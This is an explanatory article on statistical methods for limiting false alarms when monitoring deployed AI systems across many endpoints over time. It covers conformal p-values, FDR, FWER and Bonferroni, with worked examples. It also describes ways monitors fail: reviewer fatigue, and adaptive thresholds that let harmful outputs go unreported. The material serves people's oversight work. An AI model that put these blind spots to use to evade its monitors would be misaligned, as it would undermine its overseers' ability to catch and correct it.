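# Controlling false alarms when deployed AI systems are monitored over time and across many endpoints

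## What a monitor decides and which false alarms it can promise to limit

Organisations usually keep checking an AI system after they deploy it, because no test before release can reproduce everything that users, software tools and later updates will do to it. A monitor is the program that does this checking. It computes a numerical score from what it observes, compares the score with a threshold and issues a verdict of alarm or no alarm. One verdict may cover a single output, a batch of answers or a whole run of an agent (a language model that acts through software tools). An endpoint is one separately monitored deployment, such as one provider's copy of a model or one installation of a coding agent. The observations and verdicts from one endpoint form a stream, and all the endpoints that one operator monitors form a fleet.

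Almost any monitor that can detect trouble will sometimes raise a false alarm. Statistical methods for limiting false alarms differ in what they cover. A cap on the chance of error in one verdict is a poor guide to the errors in a month of verdicts, because the chances accumulate, and to the reliability of a list of suspect endpoints. The stronger limits come from sequential analysis, which deals with data that arrive over time, and multiple testing, which deals with many questions at once.

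### What monitors watch

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It sorts monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure runs reliably, how people interact with it, how well it withstands attack and misuse, whether it complies with the rules, and what large-scale effects it has. The workshop participants were less sure how to turn these observations into decisions. They asked how to establish a performance baseline, wanted thresholds for how far a system may drift from it before someone reviews the system, and found it unclear what to do once an anomaly appears.

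A monitor can most simply score a single output, for instance with a classifier for unsafe content. For an agent, it often makes more sense to score the whole run, since harm may come from a sequence of steps that each look harmless. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), which studies monitors that read an agent's internal activations, points out that a false-alarm budget needs a stated operational unit, such as a step or a run. If a run has fifty steps, one false alarm per hundred steps averages out to one every two runs, which is fifty times as many as one per hundred runs.

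Other monitors track a rate, such as the share of answers that are wrong. Learning which answers were wrong is difficult because correct labels often arrive late, cost money or never come, as Rao and colleagues' literature review found. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists substitutes that an operator can track instead, including users' corrections, the consistency of retrieved documents and a calibration score (a measure of whether the system's stated confidence matches its accuracy).

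A monitor may also check only whether the model behind an endpoint has changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), which ran its change detector on 131 endpoints from 34 providers, reports that providers change models for safety updates, lower costs or new infrastructure, often without notice. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) introduces Stability Monitor, a commercial-style system that continuously fingerprints endpoints and sends change alerts to engineering, security and compliance teams.

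*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest field record of this kind, covering 189 endpoints from 10 providers monitored hourly for more than four months. Each query contained the single letter "x" and requested one token (a word or piece of a word), along with the log probabilities the model gave its leading candidates for that token. These numbers fluctuate even when nothing has changed, because servers process requests in varying batches and on varying hardware. The monitor therefore compared the averages over 24 queries with the averages over the previous 24. It reported a change when the difference exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent mean.

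The result was 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Nobody outside the providers can tell how many were false alarms. Chauvin and colleagues wrote to some of the providers. Two did not answer and two declined to give details, though one of these added that it makes changes regularly. The twelve-deviation rule is a sensible judgement about which shifts deserve attention, but it does not come with a false-alarm probability, so an operator cannot tell from it how many needless investigations to expect.

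### Why false alarms matter

Each alarm takes a reviewer's time. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of security operations centres, which triage automatic intrusion alerts. Analysts there face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss critical signals; 71% of analysts report burnout. Alarms about AI agents may be even harder to review. When a monitor flags a bank's onboarding agent for a possible compliance violation, the reviewer has to decide whether the agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory, which requires knowledge of the field.

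AI is already adding to the number of security alerts. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reported that AI-related security alerts rose 685% between February and June 2026, and that 94.1% of them were noise. These figures come from a trade publication and depend heavily on whose alerts were counted and who decided what was noise, so they are better evidence that alerts are increasing than of how large the increase is.

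People who see too many needless requests stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue and reports that users who had to approve each of the coding agent's commands paid less attention over time to what they approved. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session where one prompt, partway through, showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The same article reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, though this proves little by itself because most commands are probably safe.

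Anthropic published these numbers to justify a product that replaces the prompts with an automatic check, and the testers had less to lose because they were not working on their own code. Part of the decline may also be a selection effect, because people who click quickly reach the fiftieth prompt sooner. Even allowing generously for these limitations, the finding is evidence against any scheme that relies on a person to read a long run of mostly groundless warnings.

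A more sensitive monitor may be less safe, because false alarms use up the attention that reviewers need for true ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable above a certain workload, and found that escalating more actions beyond that point can let more dangerous ones through. This result follows from the assumed fatigue, and the study used no human data.

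Some recent proposals therefore start from how much reviewers can handle. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum sustainable load per reviewer and requiring the operator to slow the agents down, pause the low-priority ones or add reviewers when the system exceeds it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) uses review capacity to set the false-alarm rate that a monitor may have. Its example is a 2024 study by Greenblatt and colleagues, in which reviewers could audit only 2% of an AI system's runs.

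Some monitors cannot meet a given limit on false alarms at any threshold. Suppose a monitor scores runs from 1 to 10 and gives 3% of harmless runs a 10. Even the strictest threshold then flags 3% of harmless runs, so the monitor cannot meet a limit of 2%.

An operator can also estimate false alarms after the fact. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises teams to have people adjudicate the flagged cases and sample unflagged cases for misses. Someone has to be responsible for that work. In a survey of 2,050 IT and engineering professionals by the software company Splunk, reported in Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations*, 38% said their organisation had not decided who is responsible for a misbehaving agent. Adjudication is worth doing in any case, but it gives an estimate only after people have reviewed the cases, whereas a statistical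 guarantee applies beforehand if its assumptions hold.

### Null hypotheses, p-values and stopping times

Such a guarantee starts from a *null hypothesis*, the statement that nothing is wrong with a stream. Chauvin and colleagues take as theirs that the endpoint's responses follow the same distribution in both periods. A monitor of error rates might use the hypothesis that the model errs on at most 2% of questions. A *false alarm* is an alarm that the monitor raises while the null hypothesis is true, for instance when an unchanged model happens to give an unusual batch of answers.

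The null hypothesis determines which alarms count as false. Suppose a provider moves a model to new hardware and the outputs shift slightly, but the error rate stays at or below 2%. An alarm is correct if the null hypothesis is "nothing has changed" and false if it is "the error rate is still at most 2%". Either way, the operator may call it noise. No statistical method will remove alarms about real but unimportant changes, so avoiding them requires a different null hypothesis.

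A *p-value* is a number between 0 and 1 that is small when the data fit the null hypothesis poorly. It is defined so that, when the null hypothesis is true, it falls to α or below with probability at most α, for every α. Chauvin and colleagues compute one by pooling the two batches of responses, splitting the pool at random many times, and finding the fraction of splits that produce a difference at least as large as the real one. If 20 splits in 1,000 do so, the p-value is 0.02, and a monitor with α = 0.05 raises an alarm.

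Reshuffling observations is valid only if they are *exchangeable* under the null hypothesis, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. An unchanged model's answers to randomly drawn prompts meet this condition, but successive turns of a conversation do not, because each reply affects the next question. Xie considers exchangeability hard to justify for deployed language models in general, because users adapt to earlier answers, document collections change, and tool results enter later prompts.

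A *filtration* is the record of what information is available at each moment. At 14:00, it contains every score up to 14:00 and nothing later. A *stopping time* is a rule for when to stop or report that uses only this record. "Report at the first alarm" is a stopping time, but "report one hour before the first alarm" is not, because it requires knowing the future. Xie writes the alarm as a stopping time, $\tau = \inf\{t \ge 1 : W_t > b\}$, the first time that a detection statistic $W_t$ exceeds a threshold $b$.

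Operators follow stopping rules even if they don't call them that. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) gives examples of users who stop at the first declared change, after several changes, or when the resources for monitoring run out. An ordinary p-value is valid at an hour the operator fixed in advance but may fail at one chosen after looking at the data. Test martingales and e-values address this problem.

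### Six promises

Suppose an operator monitors 200 endpoints, close to the number that Chauvin and colleagues watched. The monitor issues one verdict per endpoint per hour, or 144,000 verdicts in a 30-day month. For each endpoint, the null hypothesis is that its model still behaves as it did when monitoring began. From time to time, the operator receives a list of flagged endpoints to investigate.

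Six promises about false alarms are in common use. In the table, $N$ is the number of endpoints on the current list, and $V$ is the number of those with nothing wrong. The last five definitions follow Dandapanthula and Ramdas.

| Promise | Definition | The operator's question |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm chance per verdict | Probability of an alarm at one fixed time, when the null hypothesis is true | If this endpoint is fine, how likely is an alarm this hour? |
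| Chance of ever raising a false alarm | Probability of at least one alarm, at any time, on a stream that never changes | Can I trust an alarm from this endpoint whenever it comes, however often I have looked? |
| Average run length (ARL) | Expected time to the first false alarm when nothing ever changes | How long will the monitor run, on average, before it first calls me out for nothing? |
| Expected number of false flags, or per-family error rate (PFER) | $E[V]$ | How many needless investigations should I plan for with this list? |
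| Family-wise error rate (FWER) | $P(V \ge 1)$ | How likely is it that at least one endpoint on this list is there by mistake? |
| False discovery rate (FDR) | $E[V / \max(N, 1)]$ | What share of this list should I expect to be a waste of time? |

The per-verdict promise limits how often a healthy endpoint raises an alarm. People easily mistake this for a limit on the share of alarms that come from healthy endpoints, which also depends on how common real trouble is. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* makes this point about benchmarks, which contain far more misuse than real traffic does, so the share of correct flags in a benchmark poorly predicts the share in deployment. Of the six promises, the FDR comes closest to what the operator wanted to know, which is how many of the alarms are false.

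On a single stream that never changes, a monitor with a finite ARL will eventually raise a false alarm, so it cannot also keep the chance of ever raising one below 1. An operator has to choose between a monitor that will probably never raise a false alarm on a healthy stream and one that raises one only at long intervals. Dandapanthula and Ramdas also stress that an ARL for each stream separately gives no control over the list of flagged streams.

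The three measures for lists stand in a fixed order. The false share of a list is never more than 1, and it is 0 when the list contains no false flag; the count $V$, in turn, is at least 1 as soon as there is one. Hence

$$\frac{V}{\max(N,1)} \;\le\; \mathbf{1}\{V \ge 1\} \;\le\; V,$$

where the middle term equals 1 if there is a false flag and 0 otherwise. Averaging over all possible outcomes gives FDR ≤ FWER ≤ PFER. A list of ten flags with one mistake shows how they differ: it has a false share of 0.1, yet under the FWER it counts as a complete failure. When the whole fleet is healthy the difference between FDR and FWER vanishes, because every flag is then false and any non-empty list has a false share of 1. An FDR limit of 10% therefore also means that a healthy fleet produces a non-empty list at most 10% of the time.

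Which guarantee to choose depends on what happens after an alarm. Xie lists recalibrating, switching to a fallback system, auditing, human review and suspending a feature as possible responses. If a flag automatically suspends a service that customers depend on, even one mistake may be intolerable, and the FWER is the natural choice to control. If a flag opens a ticket for an engineer, a list of flags that is 90% correct is still useful, and controlling the FDR instead allows more detections from the same evidence. A team with a fixed number of hours to investigate flags may prefer to cap the expected number of false ones.

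The list measures are averages over possible outcomes, so half of this week's list could be wrong even with an FDR of 10%. They also cover only the endpoints flagged at the time of the report. A dashboard that still displays every past flag shows a different list, and Dandapanthula and Ramdas warn that their guarantees may not apply to it.

All six promises limit only false alarms, so a monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies them all, with an infinite ARL. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* accordingly defines the task as choosing, among the thresholds whose false-alarm rate stays within the budget α, the one that detects the most.

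## What a conformal guarantee on a single verdict promises

To choose a threshold that stays within a false-alarm budget, an operator needs to know how the monitor's scores are distributed when nothing is wrong. That distribution is usually unknown. For example, a model that rates how suspicious outputs are from 0 to 1 might give harmless ones a 0.9 once in fifty times or once in five thousand. Conformal prediction, a family of methods that Vovk, Gammerman and others developed from the late 1990s, works without knowing the distribution by ranking each new score among scores from normal cases. It provides the first of the six promises, a cap on the false-alarm chance of one verdict, for any scoring method and any data distribution.

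### The test, step by step

The simplest version, split conformal, works as follows in the notation of Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*:

1. Collect observations from normal operation and divide them into a training set and a calibration set of $n$ observations.
2. Use only the training set to build a score function $s$ that gives higher values to more unusual observations.
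3. Compute the scores $S_1, \dots, S_n$ of the calibration observations.
4. Compute the score $S_{n+1}$ of the new observation and its *conformal p-value*,

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i \le n : S_i \ge S_{n+1}\}}{n+1}.$$

5. Raise an alarm if $p \le \alpha$.

With $n = 999$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, if four calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, then $p = 5/1000 = 0.005$ and the monitor raises an alarm. If thirty are, then $p = 31/1000 = 0.031$ and it does not. The monitor raises an alarm only if at most nine calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, so the tenth-highest calibration score is a fixed threshold that the new score must exceed.

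The 1 in the numerator counts the new observation itself. Without it, $p$ would be 0 whenever the new score was the highest of all, which happens to one healthy observation in 1,000. A monitor with $\alpha = 0.0001$ would then raise false alarms ten times as often as allowed. Including the 1 keeps $p$ at or above $1/(n+1)$, so a monitor with fewer than 99 calibration scores can never raise an alarm at the 1% level.

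### Why the false-alarm chance is at most α

The proof assumes that the $n+1$ scores are exchangeable when nothing is wrong. For each $i$ from 1 to $n+1$, let $R_i$ be the number of scores, including $S_i$ itself, that are at least as high as $S_i$, so the highest score has $R_i = 1$ and the next has $R_i = 2$. The p-value is $R_{n+1}/(n+1)$, and the monitor raises an alarm exactly when $R_{n+1} \le k$, where $k$ is $\alpha(n+1)$ rounded down.

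By exchangeability, every score has the same chance of landing among the top ranks. The chance for the new score therefore equals the average over all $n+1$ scores:

$$P(R_{n+1} \le k) = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1} P(R_i \le k) = \frac{E\big[\#\{i : R_i \le k\}\big]}{n+1} \le \frac{k}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The first inequality holds because at most $k$ scores can have $R_i \le k$. Every score in that group is at least as high as the group's lowest score, so the lowest score's $R_i$ is at least the size of the group. That $R_i$ is also at most $k$, so the group has at most $k$ members.

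Without ties, exactly $k$ scores have $R_i \le k$, so the false-alarm chance is exactly $k/(n+1)$, or 1% in the example. Ties make the test more conservative. The earlier monitor, which gives 3% of harmless runs a 10, would almost never raise an alarm at $\alpha = 0.02$ because even its top score has a p-value near 0.03. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes a version that breaks ties at random and so uses the whole false-alarm budget.

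The guarantee holds even if the score is poor. A monitor that assigned random numbers would satisfy it but would catch only 1% of the harmful outputs. However, the operator must choose the score function before looking at the calibration scores. Angelopoulos and colleagues include an exercise in which someone has two prediction models and keeps the one with the lower error on the calibration data. The guarantee then no longer holds, even with exchangeable data, because the model was selected for its fit to the calibration set and not to the new observation.

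### What one calibration set delivers

The probability in the proof is taken over two random draws, the calibration set and the new observation. Statisticians call this *marginal validity*. Most operators draw the calibration set once and then use it for months. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) describe a company that pays for one expensive set of clean data and builds its detector from it in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. Marginal validity limits the false alarm rate only on average across companies with different data sets, so this company's detector may exceed the limit if its own set is an unlucky draw.

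The size of the risk can be calculated if the observations are independent draws from one distribution and the scores are continuous. Replace each score by the fraction of healthy observations that would score below it. These fractions are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, whatever the original distribution. The realised false-alarm rate is the distance between 1 and the $\ell$-th highest of $n$ such uniform numbers, where $\ell$ is $(n+1)\alpha$ rounded down. This distance follows a standard distribution:

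$$\text{realised false-alarm rate} \sim \mathrm{Beta}(\ell,\; n+1-\ell).$$

With 999 calibration scores and $\alpha = 0.01$, the distribution is Beta(10, 990), which has a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of about 0.31 percentage points. About 46% of calibration sets give a rate above 1%. The table shows how the spread shrinks with more calibration scores at the same $\alpha$.

| Calibration scores | Threshold | Range of realised rates for the middle 90% of calibration sets | Chance of a rate above 1.5% |
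|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | highest score | 0.05% to 3.0% | 22% |
| 999 | 10th-highest score | 0.54% to 1.57% | 7% |
| 9,999 | 100th-highest score | 0.84% to 1.17% | below 0.01% |

An unlucky calibration set distorts the false alarm rate for as long as the operator uses it. Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 harmless outputs against the same 999 scores. The operator would plan for 1,000 false alarms, but the expected number ranges from about 540 to 1,570 across the middle 90% of calibration sets. Checking more outputs against the same scores will not bring the rate closer to the planned 1%.

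Bates and colleagues note that the spread of the false alarm rate, relative to its mean, is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$. An operator who lowers the limit from 1% to 0.1% therefore needs about ten times as many calibration scores to keep the same relative precision.

An operator can also demand that the realised rate stay within the limit for nearly all calibration sets. This is *calibration-conditional validity*, and it requires a stricter threshold. To have at least 95% confidence that the realised rate is at most 1%, an operator with 999 calibration scores would set the threshold at the fifth-highest score instead of the tenth-highest. The average false-alarm rate falls to 0.5%, and only about 3% of calibration sets give a rate above 1%. With the sixth-highest score, that share would be almost 7%, which exceeds the 5% allowed. The stricter threshold also makes the monitor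 miss some trouble that the lower one would have caught.

That calculation applies only to a single threshold chosen in advance. Bates and colleagues also construct p-values that are valid at every threshold simultaneously, with a chosen level of confidence over the random draw of the calibration set. With 1,000 calibration scores and 90% confidence, their adjustment raises an ordinary p-value from about 0.025 to 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value from about 0.001 to 0.0046. Procedures that choose the threshold after seeing the p-values need this stronger form of validity to be reliable for the operator's own calibration set.

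All these results require independent observations. Exchangeability is enough for the marginal guarantee, but Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that it does not ensure that the distribution of calibration scores approaches the true distribution as the number of scores grows.

### Verdicts that share a calibration set

Two independent healthy observations have dependent p-values if the monitor compares both with the same calibration scores. When those scores happen to be low, both p-values tend to be too small.

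The effect is tiny for any one pair. Bates and colleagues show that the correlation is $1/(n+2)$, or about 0.001 with 999 calibration scores. It becomes serious when evidence from many verdicts is combined. Fisher's combination test, for example, sums the logarithms of the p-values to judge whether a batch contains any outlier. Bates and colleagues calculate that, with a large calibration set and a batch three times as large, a test designed for a 5% error rate has an actual error rate of 20.5%. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the rate is more than 71%. Shared calibration error also spoils a test martingale (a running total of evidence against the null hypothesis) built on a frozen calibration set.

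Other procedures remain valid because the dependence between the p-values is positive. Bates and colleagues prove that conformal p-values satisfy *positive regression dependence on a subset*, or PRDS. Roughly, a higher p-value for one healthy observation never makes high p-values for the others less likely. Formally, a set $A$ of p-value lists is "increasing" if raising an entry never takes a list out of $A$. PRDS requires that, for every increasing set $A$ and every healthy observation $i$, the probability $P\big((p_1, \dots, p_m) \in A \mid p_i = x\big)$ never falls as $x$ rises. The theorem assumes continuous scores, and healthy observations that are independent of each other and of the calibration data.

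Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof. Take a healthy new observation, call it number 1, and pool its score with the $n$ calibration scores. For every other new observation $i$, let $C_i$ be the number of pooled scores at least as high as its own. The counts $C_i$ do not depend on which member of the pool was the new observation, so they carry no information about its rank $(n+1)p_1$. The other p-values can be recovered as

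$$p_i = \frac{1 + C_i - \mathbf{1}\{C_i \ge (n+1)p_1\}}{n+1}.$$

The subtracted term removes observation 1 from the count if its score was at least as high as that of observation $i$. If $p_1$ rises while the counts stay the same, this term can only change from 1 to 0, so no other p-value can fall.

PRDS matters because the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure remains valid under it. This procedure is the standard way to turn a list of p-values into a list of flags while limiting the FDR. Hennhöfer and colleagues demonstrated it on Shuttle, a standard benchmark for anomaly detection, with 1,000 calibration observations and an FDR limit of 20%. The procedure found 99% of the anomalies, and 18% of its flags were false.

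This FDR guarantee again holds on average over calibration sets. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) gives bounds on the actual share of false flags in a particular list, which hold with high probability at all thresholds at once. These bounds still hold if the operator loosens the threshold after seeing too few flags, a change that voids the FDR guarantee.

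### Limiting a loss instead of an alarm

Counting alarms ignores that some do more harm than others. If a monitor can block individual actions of an agent, for example, the operator may care about the share of a healthy run's actions that it blocks, which can be anything from 0 to 1. *Conformal risk control* limits the expected value of such a loss. It requires that the loss never rise when the threshold $\lambda$ rises, which is true here because a higher threshold blocks fewer actions.

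The method computes the average loss $\hat R(\lambda)$ over $n$ healthy calibration runs and picks the lowest threshold at which

$$\hat R(\lambda) \le \alpha - \frac{1-\alpha}{n}.$$

With 999 runs and $\alpha = 0.01$, the losses may add up to at most 9, compared with 9.99 if the operator required an average of 1%. The limit is lower to allow for the new run, whose loss cannot exceed 1. If the operator could include that run and choose the lowest threshold with an average loss of at most 1% over all 1,000 runs, the new run's expected loss would be at most 1% by exchangeability. The actual rule always picks a threshold at least as high as that one, and a higher threshold cannot increase the loss, so the same bound holds. If the loss is 1 for an alarm and 0 for none, the method reduces to the split-conformal test.

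An expected loss of 1% can mean that the monitor blocks one action in a hundred in every run, or that it blocks every action in one run in a hundred and none in the others. The expectation also averages over calibration sets, so the expected loss with the operator's own set may be higher than 1%.

*Learn-then-Test* addresses the second problem. For each candidate threshold, it tests the hypothesis that the expected loss exceeds $\alpha$ and accepts the threshold only if that hypothesis is rejected. Suppose 4 of 999 independent healthy outputs score above 0.95. If the true false-alarm rate were 1% or more, the probability of 4 or fewer such scores would be at most 2.9%, so the operator can reject the hypothesis at the 5% level and accept the threshold. If 6 outputs score above 0.94, the corresponding probability is about 13%, so the operator can't accept that threshold. Testing many thresholds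 increases the chance of accepting a bad one by luck. One remedy is to start from the strictest threshold, work down in a fixed order and stop at the first failure.

Learn-then-Test gives a threshold whose true false-alarm rate is at most 1%, with at least 95% confidence over the calibration draw. For a frozen monitor, this is more useful than a bound on expected loss, because it applies to each later verdict as long as healthy data keep the same distribution. The method also works for losses that rise over some ranges of the threshold and fall over others. But it needs independent calibration data, and the operator gets no warning when the bound fails, which can happen in up to 5% of calibration draws.

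### Adjusting the threshold as verdicts come in

The methods so far assume that the future resembles the calibration data. *Adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drops this assumption and corrects itself after each outcome. In a close variant that Angelopoulos and colleagues analyse, the threshold $q_t$ moves by the rule

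$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(\mathrm{err}_t - \alpha),$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the score at time $t$ exceeded the threshold and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ is a step size. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\eta = 0.05$, each exceedance raises the threshold by 0.0495 and each quiet verdict lowers it by 0.0005, so the two balance when one verdict in a hundred is an exceedance.

If scores lie between 0 and 1, the threshold cannot wander far. Above 1 no score can exceed it, so it must fall; below 0 every score exceeds it, so it must rise. Adding up the rule over $T$ verdicts shows that the total excess of errors over $\alpha T$ equals the net movement of the threshold divided by $\eta$. It follows that

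$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{1+\eta}{\eta T}.$$

After 10,000 verdicts with $\eta = 0.05$, the average exceedance rate is certain to be within 0.21 percentage points of 1%. This holds for any sequence of scores, including one an adversary chose.

This generality is a drawback for a monitor. If the operator counts every alarm as an error, the rule holds the total alarm rate near 1% even when the model breaks. If half of the outputs suddenly become harmful and score high, the threshold will rise until only about one output in a hundred raises an alarm, and most of the harmful outputs will go unreported. To control false alarms, the operator would have to update only on healthy observations, and identifying those requires labels that deployed systems often lack.

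A guarantee on the long-run average also allows stretches with a high error rate. Angelopoulos and colleagues report that with a constant step size, the chance of an exceedance keeps swinging between values near 0 and values near 1, even on independent data from a single distribution. Step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate prevent this if the score function stabilizes, but the monitor then reacts more slowly to change. Earlier bounds over shorter periods assumed that the size of the shift is known and that the model is never refitted. A follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), gives such bounds without these assumptions. Converting its bounds into an error rate for a particular stretch still requires a smoothness assumption.

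### Later verdicts and the share of alarms that are false

None of these methods limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025) prove a corresponding result for prediction sets on independent batches of data in *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction*. If each batch has at least 199 calibration points and no ties, and each set contains the true value with 99% probability, the probability that all the sets do so falls below 99% by the third batch. Conformal risk control has the same gap because it limits the expected loss on only one new run. Learn-then-Test limits the rate at which a fixed threshold produces false alarms, but they still accumulate at that rate. Adaptive conformal inference is designed to produce exceedances at a steady rate.

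Even at a fixed false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are false also depends on how many outputs are harmful. Suppose a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate catches 80% of harmful outputs. Among 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are harmful, it raises about 160 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so 38% of the alarms are false. If only 20 outputs are harmful, the same monitor, with the same calibration set and guarantee, raises 16 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so 86% of the alarms are false.

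Learn-then-Test could in principle limit the false share directly, since it does not need a loss that falls steadily with the threshold. But the operator would need labelled calibration data with the same proportion of harmful outputs as live traffic. That proportion is seldom known and can change from week to week.

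## How false alarms add up over time and across endpoints

Suppose that all 200 endpoints in the earlier example are healthy and that each hourly verdict has exactly a 1% chance of being a false alarm. The 144,000 verdicts in a 30-day month then produce 1,440 false alarms on average, even though each verdict stays within the monitor's guaranteed false-alarm rate.

If the verdicts are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among $m$ of them is $1 - 0.99^m$, which grows quickly:

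| Period | Verdicts | Expected false alarms | Chance of at least one, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One endpoint, one hour | 1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| One endpoint, one day | 24 | 0.24 | 21% |
| One endpoint, 30 days | 720 | 7.2 | 99.9% |
| Whole fleet, one hour | 200 | 2 | 87% |
| Whole fleet, one day | 4,800 | 48 | almost 100% |

Monitoring more endpoints also shortens the run length, which is the time until the first false alarm. A single endpoint runs for 100 hours on average before its first false alarm, but the fleet runs for only a little over one hour. For the fleet to average a month before its first false alarm, each endpoint would need an average run length of about 144,000 hours, or 16 years.

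### Why false alarms arrive in clumps

The values in the third column of the table, $E[V] = m\alpha$, hold even if the verdicts are not independent. The number of false alarms $V$ is a sum of $m$ indicators, each equal to 1 if its verdict is a false alarm and 0 otherwise. Each indicator has expectation $\alpha$, and the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations even when the terms are dependent.

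The last column is correct only if endpoints raise false alarms independently of each other. If all 200 endpoints always raised them together, the chance of at least one false alarm in a given hour would be 1% instead of 87%. The operator would still get 1,440 false alarms a month on average, but they would arrive in about seven bursts of 200.

A milder case is more realistic. Suppose that in 5% of hours some shared disturbance, such as heavy load at a gateway, raises each endpoint's false-alarm chance to 10.5%, and that the chance is 0.5% in all other hours. The average is still 1%. But 36 bad hours now bring 21 false alarms each, more than half of the month's total, and the chance of at least one in a given hour falls to 65%. In general, if any two endpoints' verdicts have correlation $\rho$, then

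$$\mathrm{Var}(V) = m\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\big[1 + (m-1)\rho\big].$$

In this example $\rho$ is only about 0.05, yet the standard deviation of the hourly count rises from 1.4 to 4.6. A team with enough reviewers for two alarms an hour will be idle most of the time and overwhelmed when many alarms arrive in the same hour. It also can't conclude from a quiet week that its monitor has a low false-alarm rate.

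Dependence affects the false share of a list in a similar way. Mei and Jiang (2022), in *Asymptotic Uncertainty of False Discovery Proportion for Dependent t-Tests*, studied dependence weak enough that the false share still settles at the same value as under independence, but its variance can be very different. *Asymptotic Uncertainty of False Discovery Proportion* (2022) proves that dependence increases this variance when the test statistics are normally distributed and their correlations meet certain conditions. *A central limit theorem for the Benjamini-Hochberg false discovery proportion* (2021) describes "bursty" behaviour when a common factor affects many tests and the number of real signals is small compared with the square root of the number of tests. For 200 endpoints that square root is about 14, so a fleet with only a few drifted endpoints may well be at risk, though the result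 is about very large numbers of tests and gives no sharp cut-off.

False alarms also cluster within a single stream. A monitor that compares the last 24 hourly responses with the 24 before them reuses 47 of those 48 responses an hour later, so one outlier can distort its results for two days.

### What share of the alarms is false

Suppose that 5 of the 200 endpoints have drifted and that the monitor catches each with probability 0.5 per verdict. In an average hour it raises 2.5 correct alarms and 195 × 0.01 = 1.95 false ones, so about 44% of alarms are false. If only one endpoint has drifted, it raises 0.5 correct alarms and 1.99 false ones, so about 80% are false. Correct and false alarms are about equally common when four endpoints have drifted.

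These percentages are ratios of expected counts, so again they don't depend on the verdicts being independent. The FDR is the expected value of a ratio, so it depends on how the alarms cluster. If the verdicts are independent, the FDR of one hour's list is about 41% when five endpoints have drifted and about 72% when one has.

If the operator keeps a list of every endpoint that has raised at least one alarm, the list becomes less accurate over time. After a day, it almost certainly includes all five drifted endpoints, but it also includes about 42 healthy ones, which make up 89% of the list.

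The same day of verdicts is enough to distinguish drifted endpoints from healthy ones. A drifted endpoint raises about 12 alarms in 24 hours, while a healthy one has roughly a 1 in 300,000 chance of raising five or more if its verdicts are independent. An operator can therefore identify drifted endpoints far more reliably by counting alarms than by reacting to each one. The 1 in 300,000 figure doesn't hold when the verdicts come from overlapping windows, because a healthy endpoint can then easily raise five alarms in a row.

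### Dividing the error budget among the verdicts

The obvious repair is to make each verdict stricter. Let $A_i$ be the event that verdict $i$ is a false alarm. The *union bound*, also called the Bonferroni inequality, states that

$$P(A_1 \cup \dots \cup A_m) \le \sum_{i=1}^m P(A_i),$$

for the same reason that the FWER of a list never exceeds its expected number of false flags. It holds under any dependence. To limit the chance of any false alarm in the month to 5%, the operator can set each verdict's level at

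$$\frac{0.05}{144{,}000} \approx 3.5 \times 10^{-7}.$$

This limits the expected number of false alarms in the month to 0.05 as well.

A conformal p-value computed from $n$ calibration scores cannot fall below $1/(n+1)$, so a monitor needs about 2.88 million scores before it can raise an alarm at this level. One endpoint scored hourly would take almost 330 years to produce them. Pooling scores across the whole fleet would shorten this to 600 days, but pooling is justified only if all the endpoints have the same distribution of healthy scores. Even then, the monitor would raise an alarm only when a score exceeded all 2.88 million calibration scores.

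The p-value floor is specific to the conformal method. A permutation test on two batches of 24 responses has about $3.2 \times 10^{13}$ possible splits, so with enough computation it can produce p-values small enough for the stricter level. But the stricter level reduces detection under either method. Suppose healthy scores follow a normal distribution, and a drift raises their mean just enough for the monitor to catch half of the cases at the 1% level. At the new level, it catches about 0.4%, and the expected delay grows from two hours to ten days. Hennhöfer and colleagues likewise object that simply lowering the tolerated error rate also suppresses genuine anomalies.

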